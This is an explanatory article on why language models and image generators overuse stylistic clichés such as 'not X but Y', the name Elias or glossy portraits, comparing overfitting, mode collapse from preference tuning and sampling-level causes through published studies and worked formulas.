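# Why AI text and images repeat stylistic clichés: overfitting, mode collapse or a lower-level cause

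## What the clichés are, and what overfitting and mode collapse mean

Large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and image generators such as Midjourney repeat themselves in ways that regular users soon recognise. A chatbot that writes a thousand stories will give many of its heroes the same few names, and an image generator will light and frame unrelated scenes in similar ways. A stylistic cliché is a phrase, sentence frame or visual trait that a model produces far more often than people do in comparable work. The definition compares models with people because human writers and photographers have stock habits too, and a model that learnt from them should show those habits at about the human rate.

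Explanations for the clichés fall into three groups. The first is overfitting, meaning that the model has followed its training examples too closely. The second is mode collapse, meaning that training on people's preferences has narrowed the output towards a few favourites. The third is a lower-level cause, in the process that turns probabilities into words or noise into a picture. These causes call for different remedies, and people often confuse the first two terms in casual use, so the terms need careful definitions.

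### Clichés in text

Readers often take "not X but Y", and variants such as "It's not X, it's Y", as a sign of chatbot prose. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted several related phrases in 4,744 natural language processing papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, while "instead of", which means nearly the same, became rarer. Nobody knows how much of the 2026 text was machine-written, so a matched comparison is more informative. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers, it used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, against 0.11 in the human originals. Figures like these are cliché rates, which measure how often a given cliché occurs per 1,000 words or per 100 images, compared with a human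 baseline.

Models also overuse the "not X but Y" frame in Mandarin. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models used *bushi X, ershi Y* 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing, although the people were answering different prompts. The paper also examined whether each use was needed. Saying that the bottleneck is the disk and not the processor helps someone who has just upgraded the processor to no effect, but the contrast is unneeded if nobody had mentioned the processor. A Claude model labelled 307 uses by the five models, and the researchers audited its labels. Of these uses, 52.8% were labelled correct but unneeded, and only 1.3% defective. Under the same scheme, a third of 33 human uses were unneeded.

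Other habits appear at the start or end of an answer. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists stock openings, closing summaries and offers of further help, as well as routine praise for the question and reassurance that would fit any disclosure. It defines a verbal tic as a recurrent pattern only weakly tied to what the situation calls for, which is close to Peng and colleagues' test. Wu, Li and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

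The most extreme counts come from fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five bare prompts like "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", and more than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Such bare prompts leave everything to the model's defaults, but Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that each model and each language has its own set of overused names.

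Users call all of this "slop", but the word is a poor measure. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. Irrelevance came up most often, in nine definitions, while repetition and factual error came up in seven each, so the term covers much more than cliché. Three professional copy-editors then judged whether news articles and short answers were slop. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa understates agreement when one label is uncommon, but a statistic that allows for this still reached only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much more about which passages were at fault. In the news articles,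 between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages that another had marked.

Zamaraeva and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Each of their two readers was annoyed by about one in ten of the 2026 uses of "rather than", but they seldom picked the same ones. Since annoyance depends partly on the reader, there is good reason to base the argument about causes on counts of named phrases, which are the same whoever does the counting.

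### Clichés in images

Fewer studies have counted clichés in images than in text. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the signs that give away images made by 2024 versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The stylistic signs include waxy or glossy skin, excessively soft hair and a cinematic look, like that of a photo shoot. Stylistic signs appeared in nearly a third of the 218 images the researchers annotated. But they had first picked the most convincing images from more than 3,000, so that share doesn't show how common these signs are in the generators' unselected output.

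The blog post *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) gives a similar list for the "AI look": overly smooth skin, shallow depth of field, bland compositions, and colours that are oversaturated or uniformly bright. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of a model that the company markets as a fix for this look, calls oversaturated textures a known issue in the field. In the survey behind *AI-Generated Images* (2026), people gave unnaturally blurred backgrounds as one reason they thought a picture was artificial.

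Background blur in AI portraits is a cliché only if it appears more often than in photographers' own portraits. Portrait photographers blur backgrounds on purpose, and Kamali and colleagues describe the close-up portrait as a type that often has a blurred or minimal background. Users also describe golden late-afternoon light and centered subjects as clichés, but this is based on their impressions rather than measurement. Prompts probably account for some of the golden light. For example, the sample prompt that Krea (2026) supplies with its image model Krea 2 asks for a fox in fresh snow at "golden hour".

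Whole compositions recur too. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) documents images, including one nicknamed "Lady-Birdhead", that reappear with minor variations for quite different prompts. Adding style words to the prompt changes the surface style but not the motif.

### How the two kinds of model work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text reads "the lighthouse keeper" and the model gave "keeper" a probability of 0.2,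 the loss on that token is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues any kind of document and does not yet behave as an assistant.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers apply the same loss to example prompts with answers for the model to imitate. Preference tuning comes after that. People, or a model used in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which then scores new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Both methods penalise the tuned model for moving far from a reference model, the version from which preference tuning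 started.

When someone sends the finished assistant a message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The software then draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always draws the most likely token, while higher values make unlikely tokens more probable. Each token also affects the probabilities of later ones, so one common choice early in a text can make others more likely. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, 49.1% of the stories combined a common name with a common profession and a common place.

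Most image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding a known amount of random noise to captioned pictures and teaching a network to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise using the prompt, and a procedure called the sampler removes part of the estimated noise. This repeats until a picture remains. The noise schedule sets the noise level for each step. Krea's example settings for the base version of Krea 2 use 52 steps and include a value for classifier-free guidance, which pushes the picture towards the prompt by exaggerating the prompt's effect on each step. Krea also offers a faster version that needs eight steps.

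Image models are now trained in stages that resemble those of text models. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe pretraining, an intermediate stage on selected sources, supervised fine-tuning on a small hand-picked set, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. They also say that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, but they have an interest in saying so because they develop a product that promises variety.

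### Overfitting, mode collapse and model collapse

Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on unseen examples of the same kind gets worse. To detect it, developers keep some examples out of training and compute the loss on both sets. Suppose both losses are 2.0 after one pass over the data, and five passes later the training loss has fallen to 1.1 while the held-out loss has risen to 2.4. The gap of 1.3 measures the overfitting, and the rise in the held-out loss shows that training has gone on too long.

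By this definition, a model can produce many clichés without having overfitted. If a quarter of the stories in a fine-tuning set had a hero called Elias, a model that used the name for the hero in a quarter of its own stories would have learnt the set well, and its loss on held-out stories from the same set would be low. The model would overuse the name because the set did. People who say that a chatbot has "overfitted to lighthouses" usually just mean that it mentions them too often.

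Memorisation is narrower still. A model has memorised a training example when it reproduces it closely enough to identify the source, such as by reciting a paragraph of a news article or returning a near-copy of a photograph. A model can memorise a passage that occurs thousands of times in the data even while its loss on unseen text keeps falling. Most clichés have no single source. The lighthouse stories, for example, share a name and a job but are otherwise different texts.

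The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators before diffusion models. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, roughly a common type of example in the data. In an adversarial network, a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, with no direct reward for covering all the variety in the data. In mode collapse, a generator trained on handwritten digits may produce convincing 1s and 7s but never a 4.

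Researchers later applied the term to language models, which are usually trained without a discriminator and whose base models had the variety to begin with. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, uses it for the loss of diversity that follows RLHF and similar tuning, and counts both "ChatGPTese" and "the Midjourney look" as symptoms. That usage assumes that tuning is the cause. Hamilton and Mimno instead assume overfitting, defining mode collapse as a model's tendency to overfit on a small set of samples. A definition that leaves the cause open is more useful for comparing explanations: mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on a few likely answers when many others would be acceptable.

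Under these definitions, a model can have either problem without the other. A model that had memorised ten thousand poems and recited a different one each time would be badly overfitted, but its output would be quite varied. A model that answered every request for a poem with the same competent sonnet of its own would have collapsed, though there might be no gap between its training and held-out losses. Checking for overfitting means comparing a model's performance on data it has seen with its performance on data it has not, while anyone can look for mode collapse by sampling the model repeatedly.

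Model collapse is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in a 2024 article in *Nature*. It happens when developers train each new model on the previous one's output. Rare kinds of content disappear first, and quality eventually decays. This takes several generations of models, whereas mode collapse can appear in a single round of tuning. Even specialists confuse the two, and Hamilton and Mimno cite the work on model collapse in their paragraph on mode collapse. The two are connected, because a cliché in one model's published output can enter the next model's training data. Lee and colleagues kept AI-made images out of Krea 2's pretraining because, in their experience, even a small proportion biased what the model produced.

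### What counts as a lower-level cause

Lower-level explanations attribute clichés to parts of the system other than the model's trained preferences. For text, these are the token vocabulary, the prompt format (above all the chat template) and the sampler, including its temperature. For images, they are the noise schedule and the sampler, including the number of steps and the strength of guidance. Some of these are easy to test. Anyone with access to the weights can change the temperature, drop the chat template or turn down guidance, and see whether the cliché rate changes while the trained preferences stay the same. The token vocabulary is harder to isolate because developers fix it before pretraining, so a fair test of another one requires training another model. The noise schedule is partly testable, because users can change the steps taken at generation but not the schedule the network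 was trained under.

### Cliché rate and output diversity

Complaints about sameness mix up how often a model uses clichés with its output diversity, which is how much its answers to one prompt differ from each other under repeated sampling. If you ask a model ten times for something to do at the weekend, it might suggest a different activity each time, such as a hike, a pottery class or a night market, but always add that "this is not just an outing, it's a reset." Its answers are diverse even though every one contains a cliché. Another model might reply "Visit the botanical garden before noon" all ten times, which shows no diversity even though the answer contains no cliché.

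The usual measure of variety is based on entropy. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Its exponential, *e*ᴴ, is the effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would be as varied as the observed ones. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030, and the effective number is about 2.8, compared with exactly 3 if the answers were equally likely. In the weekend example, the effective number of activities is 10 for the first model and 1 for the second.

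Mozo Quesada and colleagues use a related measure, the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. With ordinary prompting it averaged 7.3%, about what would result if a model chose among 14 equally common names. They also tried giving the models a list of banned names. The familiar names became rarer, which would have looked like success if one had counted only Elaras, but new names replaced them and began to recur too. The share of names that occur in civil registries also fell by more than half.

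An effective number depends on which answers are counted as the same. For example, two stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may be worded differently but count as one answer if only their plots are compared. The number also depends on sample size, since ten answers can contain at most ten kinds.

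## The case for overfitting: narrow demonstrations and memorised examples

A supervised fine-tuning set has few example answers compared with the number of documents in the pretraining corpus, and the people who write or select those answers often follow the same guidelines. On the overfitting explanation, a model trained for several passes on a small set of polite, tidy and carefully hedged answers may absorb their style and apply it everywhere, even to requests unlike any in the set. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe how the model overfits to the dominant patterns in the tuning data while neglecting the rare ones, and also forgets some of the variety it learnt in pretraining.

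Overfitting of this kind could lead to mode collapse because tuning sets usually pair each prompt with only one answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a random number from 1 to 100 and the answer written for it is 42. The training loss on this example is lowest when the model gives 42 a probability of 1, although a hundred other people would have written many different numbers. The model cannot predict the number on the first pass, but it can reproduce it from memory on later passes. If it ends up giving 42 a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly, its loss on the training example is 0.01. Its average loss on numbers drawn evenly from the whole range is 9.1, against 4.6 for a model that gives each number the same probability. Training on thousands of such examples might make the model concentrate too much probability on one answer in general, even for prompts outside the tuning set.

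### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd repetition in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", the model kept replying in nearly the same words that the question has no single answer, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. OpenAI's older base model, davinci, gave varied replies to the same prompt. Janus first suspected overfitting. The tuning data probably contained diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and a question about whether something is real might resemble those questions closely enough to produce the same reply.

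Janus came to doubt this explanation after trying fiction. The prompt began a story in the style of the 4chan message board, told by a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. In sample after sample, the narrator walked out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's tuning data is unlikely to have contained many such stories, let alone many with that ending. Janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When Janus rewrote parts of the reply about bugs and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence. Overfitting to particular examples no longer seemed enough to explain behaviour so far from the tuning data, and Janus attributed it to RLHF, which outsiders widely believed OpenAI had used.

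According to documentation that OpenAI published in November 2022, the company made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Janus then corrected the earlier claim that the model had been trained with RLHF. The best-known early example of "mode collapse due to RLHF" had therefore come from supervised fine-tuning, although human ratings had helped to choose the data.

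Other researchers at Conjecture replied in early 2023 with tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This model did not share the preference for 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning, and if anything expected less, because ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their evidence was thin, since they used only a few prompts and looked mostly at the probabilities of a single next token. One user who wrote a lot of poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much harder to move away from cheerful, conventional verse. Next-token entropy can miss this sameness, because a model may have many word choices at each step and still write the same sort of poem.

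The reply also weakened Janus's reason for abandoning overfitting as an explanation. At a temperature of 0.3, the narrator also left in six of the untuned davinci's ten continuations of the lawyer story. The low temperature means this doesn't exactly match what Janus saw, but it suggests that walking out was already a likely ending for that story before tuning. The random numbers are better evidence of collapse far from the tuning data. However, they count only against the idea that the model was repeating particular examples, because a model that had learnt general certainty from its examples would also produce one number more often than others.

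### How a model can overfit and still get better ratings

OpenAI had reported overfitting earlier in 2022, in its paper on InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models tuned to follow instructions. In the supervised stage, OpenAI trained on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs, or full passes over the data. The loss on held-out data started to worsen after the first epoch, but further epochs still raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

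These results are compatible because held-out loss and ratings measure different things. Held-out loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words a person wrote, so it rises sharply when the model is confident in one good answer and the person wrote another. A rater judges the quality of an answer the model has produced. As the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, it gets worse at predicting what other people would write, but those answers may be better than the average answer from a wider spread.

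InstructGPT therefore overfitted in the strict sense, and its users were better off for it. Even a competent developer may leave such overfitting uncorrected. A developer who relies on ratings has a reason to train well past the point where held-out loss is lowest, and raters who judge one prompt at a time will not notice that the model opens every answer the same way. The finding is the best historical support for the overfitting explanation, but the link from overfitting to clichés is still an inference, because neither held-out loss nor ratings measure repetition.

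### What supervised fine-tuning does to diversity

Studies from 2026 measured variety directly. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used public set of instructions with example answers. They sampled several answers to each prompt, before and after tuning, and used Self-BLEU to measure how many words and phrases the answers shared. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the answers are more alike.

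| Model | Short stories, before | Short stories, after | Short instructions, before | Short instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

The overlap rose in every comparison except Qwen-3-8B on short stories, and judged quality rose in all twelve. That model's developers had already tuned it before the experiment. Mistral, OLMo and Pythia had only been pretrained, so supervised fine-tuning alone accounts for their loss of variety.

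To find out why this happens, Klypa and Cherednichenko replaced the usual loss with focal loss, which multiplies −ln *p* by (1 − *p*)^γ. This factor is small for tokens the model already predicts well, so training concentrates on those it predicts badly. Mistral's overlap on short instructions fell from 44.5 to 29.3, with almost no loss of quality. The researchers take this as support for their view that ordinary training neglects rare patterns. But focal loss would also increase variety in a model that had learned the rare patterns accurately. Suppose 80% of the answers in a tuning set open in one way and 20% in another. The best possible model under the ordinary loss reproduces those shares, while under focal loss with γ = 2 it gives the common opening only about 63%. Because focal loss makes output more varied than the data, the drop in overlap cannot show that the original model's output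 was less varied than the data.

The strongest evidence against overfitting comes from *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers measured variety as the average entropy of the labels. Across models with different sizes and training settings, those with a lower loss on held-out tuning data wrote less varied stories. Adding more tuning examples also reduced variety. Overfitting would produce the opposite in both cases, because an overfitted model has a higher held-out loss and a larger data set is harder to overfit. In their main experiments, the researchers also made only one pass over the tuning data and chose the learning rate by its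 effect on held-out examples, which are standard precautions against overfitting.

Their explanation is that the tuning data is itself narrow. To test it, they took subsets of about 200,000 stories each from a synthetic collection and spread the topics evenly over 5, 14 or 48 values, giving entropies of 1.61, 2.64 and 3.87. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on subsets with more varied topics wrote stories with more varied topics. The subsets were about the same size, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference.

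Springer and colleagues also found a way to keep the style of the tuning answers without copying their narrow choice of subjects. During pretraining, they inserted short tags into the text giving details such as its topic, place and characters. During fine-tuning, they trained the model to write each answer from its tags, but not to choose the tags. The finished model first writes tags, much as it would have done after pretraining, and then writes an answer to fit them. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy was 8.56 before tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags recovered about 85% of the lost entropy. Both methods used the same tuning answers, so most of the collapse came from what those answers taught the model about which subjects to choose. The measure covers names, places and themes, so the result is direct evidence about clichés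 such as the lighthouse keeper called Elias, but much weaker evidence about sentence frames such as "not X but Y".

### When a close fit is overfitting

Overfitting does make output narrower when data is scarce. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate to get a ratio *R*, which is 1 when the model is as varied as the people and higher when it has collapsed. Suppose people answer a question "yes" half the time, so their collision probability is 0.5. If one small training sample leads the model to say "yes" 70% of the time and another leads it to say "yes" 30% of the time, the two models are right on average, but each has a collision probability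 of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and *R* is 1.16. Chance variation between training samples always raises the average *R* in this way. Systematic errors can raise or lower it, depending on where the model started.

More data reduces both kinds of error. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers to three large opinion surveys, giving the models each respondent's demographic group. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so they had clearly collapsed. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. They also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems. Before training, the structure of the programs was more varied than in the human solutions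 for two models and less varied for the other two. After training, all four were closer to the human level.

They also prove that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is how far its average loss per answer exceeds the lowest achievable value. An excess loss of 0.01, for example, limits the difference to 0.1, which is a useful bound for a multiple-choice survey. The bound is of little use for long texts. In a story of 500 tokens, an excess of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 2.2 rules nothing out.

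In the studies by Springer and colleagues and by Skobelev and colleagues, the model moved towards the variety of its tuning data, although more of that data reduced variety in the first study and restored it in the second. The surveys recorded the real disagreement of thousands of respondents, while a typical instruction set contains far less variety than the pretraining corpus. A model that fits such an instruction set accurately will repeat the set's habits, such as how often a story's hero is called Elias, without having overfitted.

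Defenders of the overfitting view could object to testing a model on held-out examples from its own tuning set. They could argue that demonstrations are meant to be a sample of good answers in general, so the proper test is how well the model predicts good answers by people outside the tuning set. A model that has picked up the set's habits would do badly on that test. The objection is fair, but it changes what needs fixing. If a model has learnt chance features of a small sample, the developer can stop training earlier or collect more answers of the same kind. If the sample is large and its authors all write alike, more of their answers will only reinforce their habits, and the developer needs different authors.

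### Fine-tuning on the work of single authors

If clichés come from the style of the tuning set, training on different prose should replace them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the relevant author. The researchers then fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and paired each passage with a description of its content, so that the model learnt to turn a description into that author's prose.

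When the models had only instructions and samples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, and the odds of their choosing the machine's passage as better written were 0.13 to 1. After fine-tuning, the odds were 1.87 to 1 in the machine's favour. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the passages from the prompted models and 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

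Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change largely to the removal of stylistic quirks such as clichés. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less likely experts were to choose it, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These percentages are shares of an effect on readers' choices and do not measure how common clichés were. The share could have fallen simply because Pangram now rated nearly every passage as human. The drop in detection from 97% to 3% is stronger evidence that the familiar style had gone, though it does not show which habits were lost.

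The fine-tuned models did not get their results by reproducing the books. The researchers found no verbatim copying, and the generated passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81. If so little further training can remove the chatbot style, then that style is not an inevitable result of anything fixed before tuning, such as the token vocabulary.

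The experiment is less useful for deciding whether overfitting or preference tuning originally caused the models' stylistic habits, since training on a novelist's books would overwrite those habits whatever their cause. It also cannot show whether the new models repeat themselves, because the researchers evaluated only one passage from each. A model trained on a single author could well develop new clichés over a thousand passages, just as new names replaced the ones that Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned.

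### Memorised pictures and the generic look

Image generators offer the clearest examples of memorisation. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took captions from 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. They generated 500 images for each caption and found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. The same year, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues used randomly chosen captions and found that just under 2% of the generated images strongly resembled a picture in the part of the training data they searched. These studies proved that diffusion models can copy, but Carlini's team found few copies even though they looked where copying was most likely. The glossy skin and cinematic lighting that users complain about are far more common than such copies.

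A diffusion model reaches the lowest possible training loss by reproducing its training pictures exactly, so in theory these models should copy much more than they do. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why they usually don't. The researchers trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces and tracked the quality and originality of the output during training. With a network of 4 million parameters, the generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which works out at about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points there is a long period in which the model makes good new faces without copying any.

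The delay arises from the order in which the network learns. It first learns broad, smooth regularities that hold for faces in general and would be much the same in any large sample. The fine detail that distinguishes one training picture from its neighbours takes much longer to learn, and that time grows with the number of pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that the model copies a picture once it has seen it often enough. When they used the whole data set at every step, so that each model had seen every picture equally often, larger sets still delayed copying. The held-out loss began to rise some time before copies appeared, so a diffusion model can overfit before it reproduces any training pictures.

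Their test for a copy also distinguishes near-copies from pictures that only look generic. They measured the distance from a generated picture to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the training set, and counted it as memorised if the first distance was less than a third of the second. A picture at distances of 4 and 20 has a ratio of 0.2 and counts as a copy, since it is close to one photograph and far from everything else. A portrait with the usual smooth skin and blurred background might be at distances of 14 and 15, a ratio of 0.93, because it resembles many training pictures about equally and has no single source. The test misses a perfect copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both. Duplicated photographs are also the ones that Carlini's team found easiest to extract.

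A network would also learn a generic look early, because the look holds across many pictures. If most portraits in a training set have smooth skin, a model should produce smooth skin well before it overfits, let alone copies anything. Overfitting is more plausible in the final stages of training, when developers such as Krea fine-tune on a small hand-picked set. Long training on such a set could make the model copy individual pictures as well as their shared look. Adding more pictures in the same style would delay the copying but would not change the look.

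## The case for mode collapse: how preference tuning concentrates probability

In RLHF the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. An explanation based on this process therefore doesn't depend on memorised examples or a shortage of data. Its supporters argue that a narrow range of answers is the correct solution to the optimisation problem that developers set, so better training would narrow the output further. Their argument starts from a formula derived from the definition of RLHF.

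### The target of the training

For a single prompt, let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the tuned model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Developers look for the *p* that maximises

Σ *p*(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − β ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))].

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty for differing from the reference model. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models multiplied by a strength β that the developers choose. The divergence is zero when the models agree and grows as they become more different.

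To find the best *p*, define a target distribution

*t*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*t*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of *p* from *t*. The first part is fixed, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *t*. The ideal tuned model therefore gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β).

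*Z* cancels when we compare two answers, so tuning multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference in reward. To see how strong this is, it helps to know what a reward difference means. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry rule, under which raters prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ*r*)). A difference of 0.1 then means that 52.5% of raters prefer one answer and 47.5% the other. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, the ideal tuned model treats them as follows:

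| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of the slightly preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

At β = 0.02, a preference barely above 50% becomes near-certainty. The same multiplication can make a rare phrase common. If 1% of the reference model's answers contain a certain phrase, and those answers score 0.1 higher than the rest, tuning raises their share to about 60%.

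### Collapse with a perfect optimiser

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that under common settings this target does not give high probability to all the high-reward answers. One such setting is a weak penalty, such as β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. At that strength, any measurable difference in reward puts almost all the probability on a single answer. In their small simulations, a model trained with a low β settled on the highest-reward answer. A higher β spread the probability over more of the good answers but also left more of it on bad ones.

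Collapse can also occur when rewards are equal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code, a program checks each answer and typically gives it 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Δ*r* between two correct answers is zero, so tuning doesn't change their relative odds. If the reference model favours one correct proof over another by 40 to 1, the ideal tuned model will too, at any β. This is a weaker kind of collapse than the first, since the imbalance existed before tuning. It explains why reinforcement learning fails to bring back neglected answers, but not why a model would lose variety it had before.

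When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer the trained model favors. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75, and an answer about one-seventh as likely had a reward of 1. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely after training at β = 0.132, and the model switched from the common answer to the higher-reward one as GX-Chen and colleagues lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10. Their remedy raises the reward of each good answer by just enough to offset its low starting probability, so that all good answers are equally likely in the target distribution. They report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

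Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead attribute mode collapse to the direction in which reinforcement learning measures the divergence from its target. The usual direction, reverse KL, penalises a model heavily for producing answers the target rules out and only lightly for missing some that the target allows. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this matters only if the model is too inflexible to match the target. A flexible model reaches the same distribution in either direction, they argue, so the diversity of its answers depends on whether that distribution has one peak or several. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where the network cannot represent the ideal mixture of valid answers. A small β then drives training towards the concentrated distributions that the network can represent. How often large language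 models are in that position is an open question.

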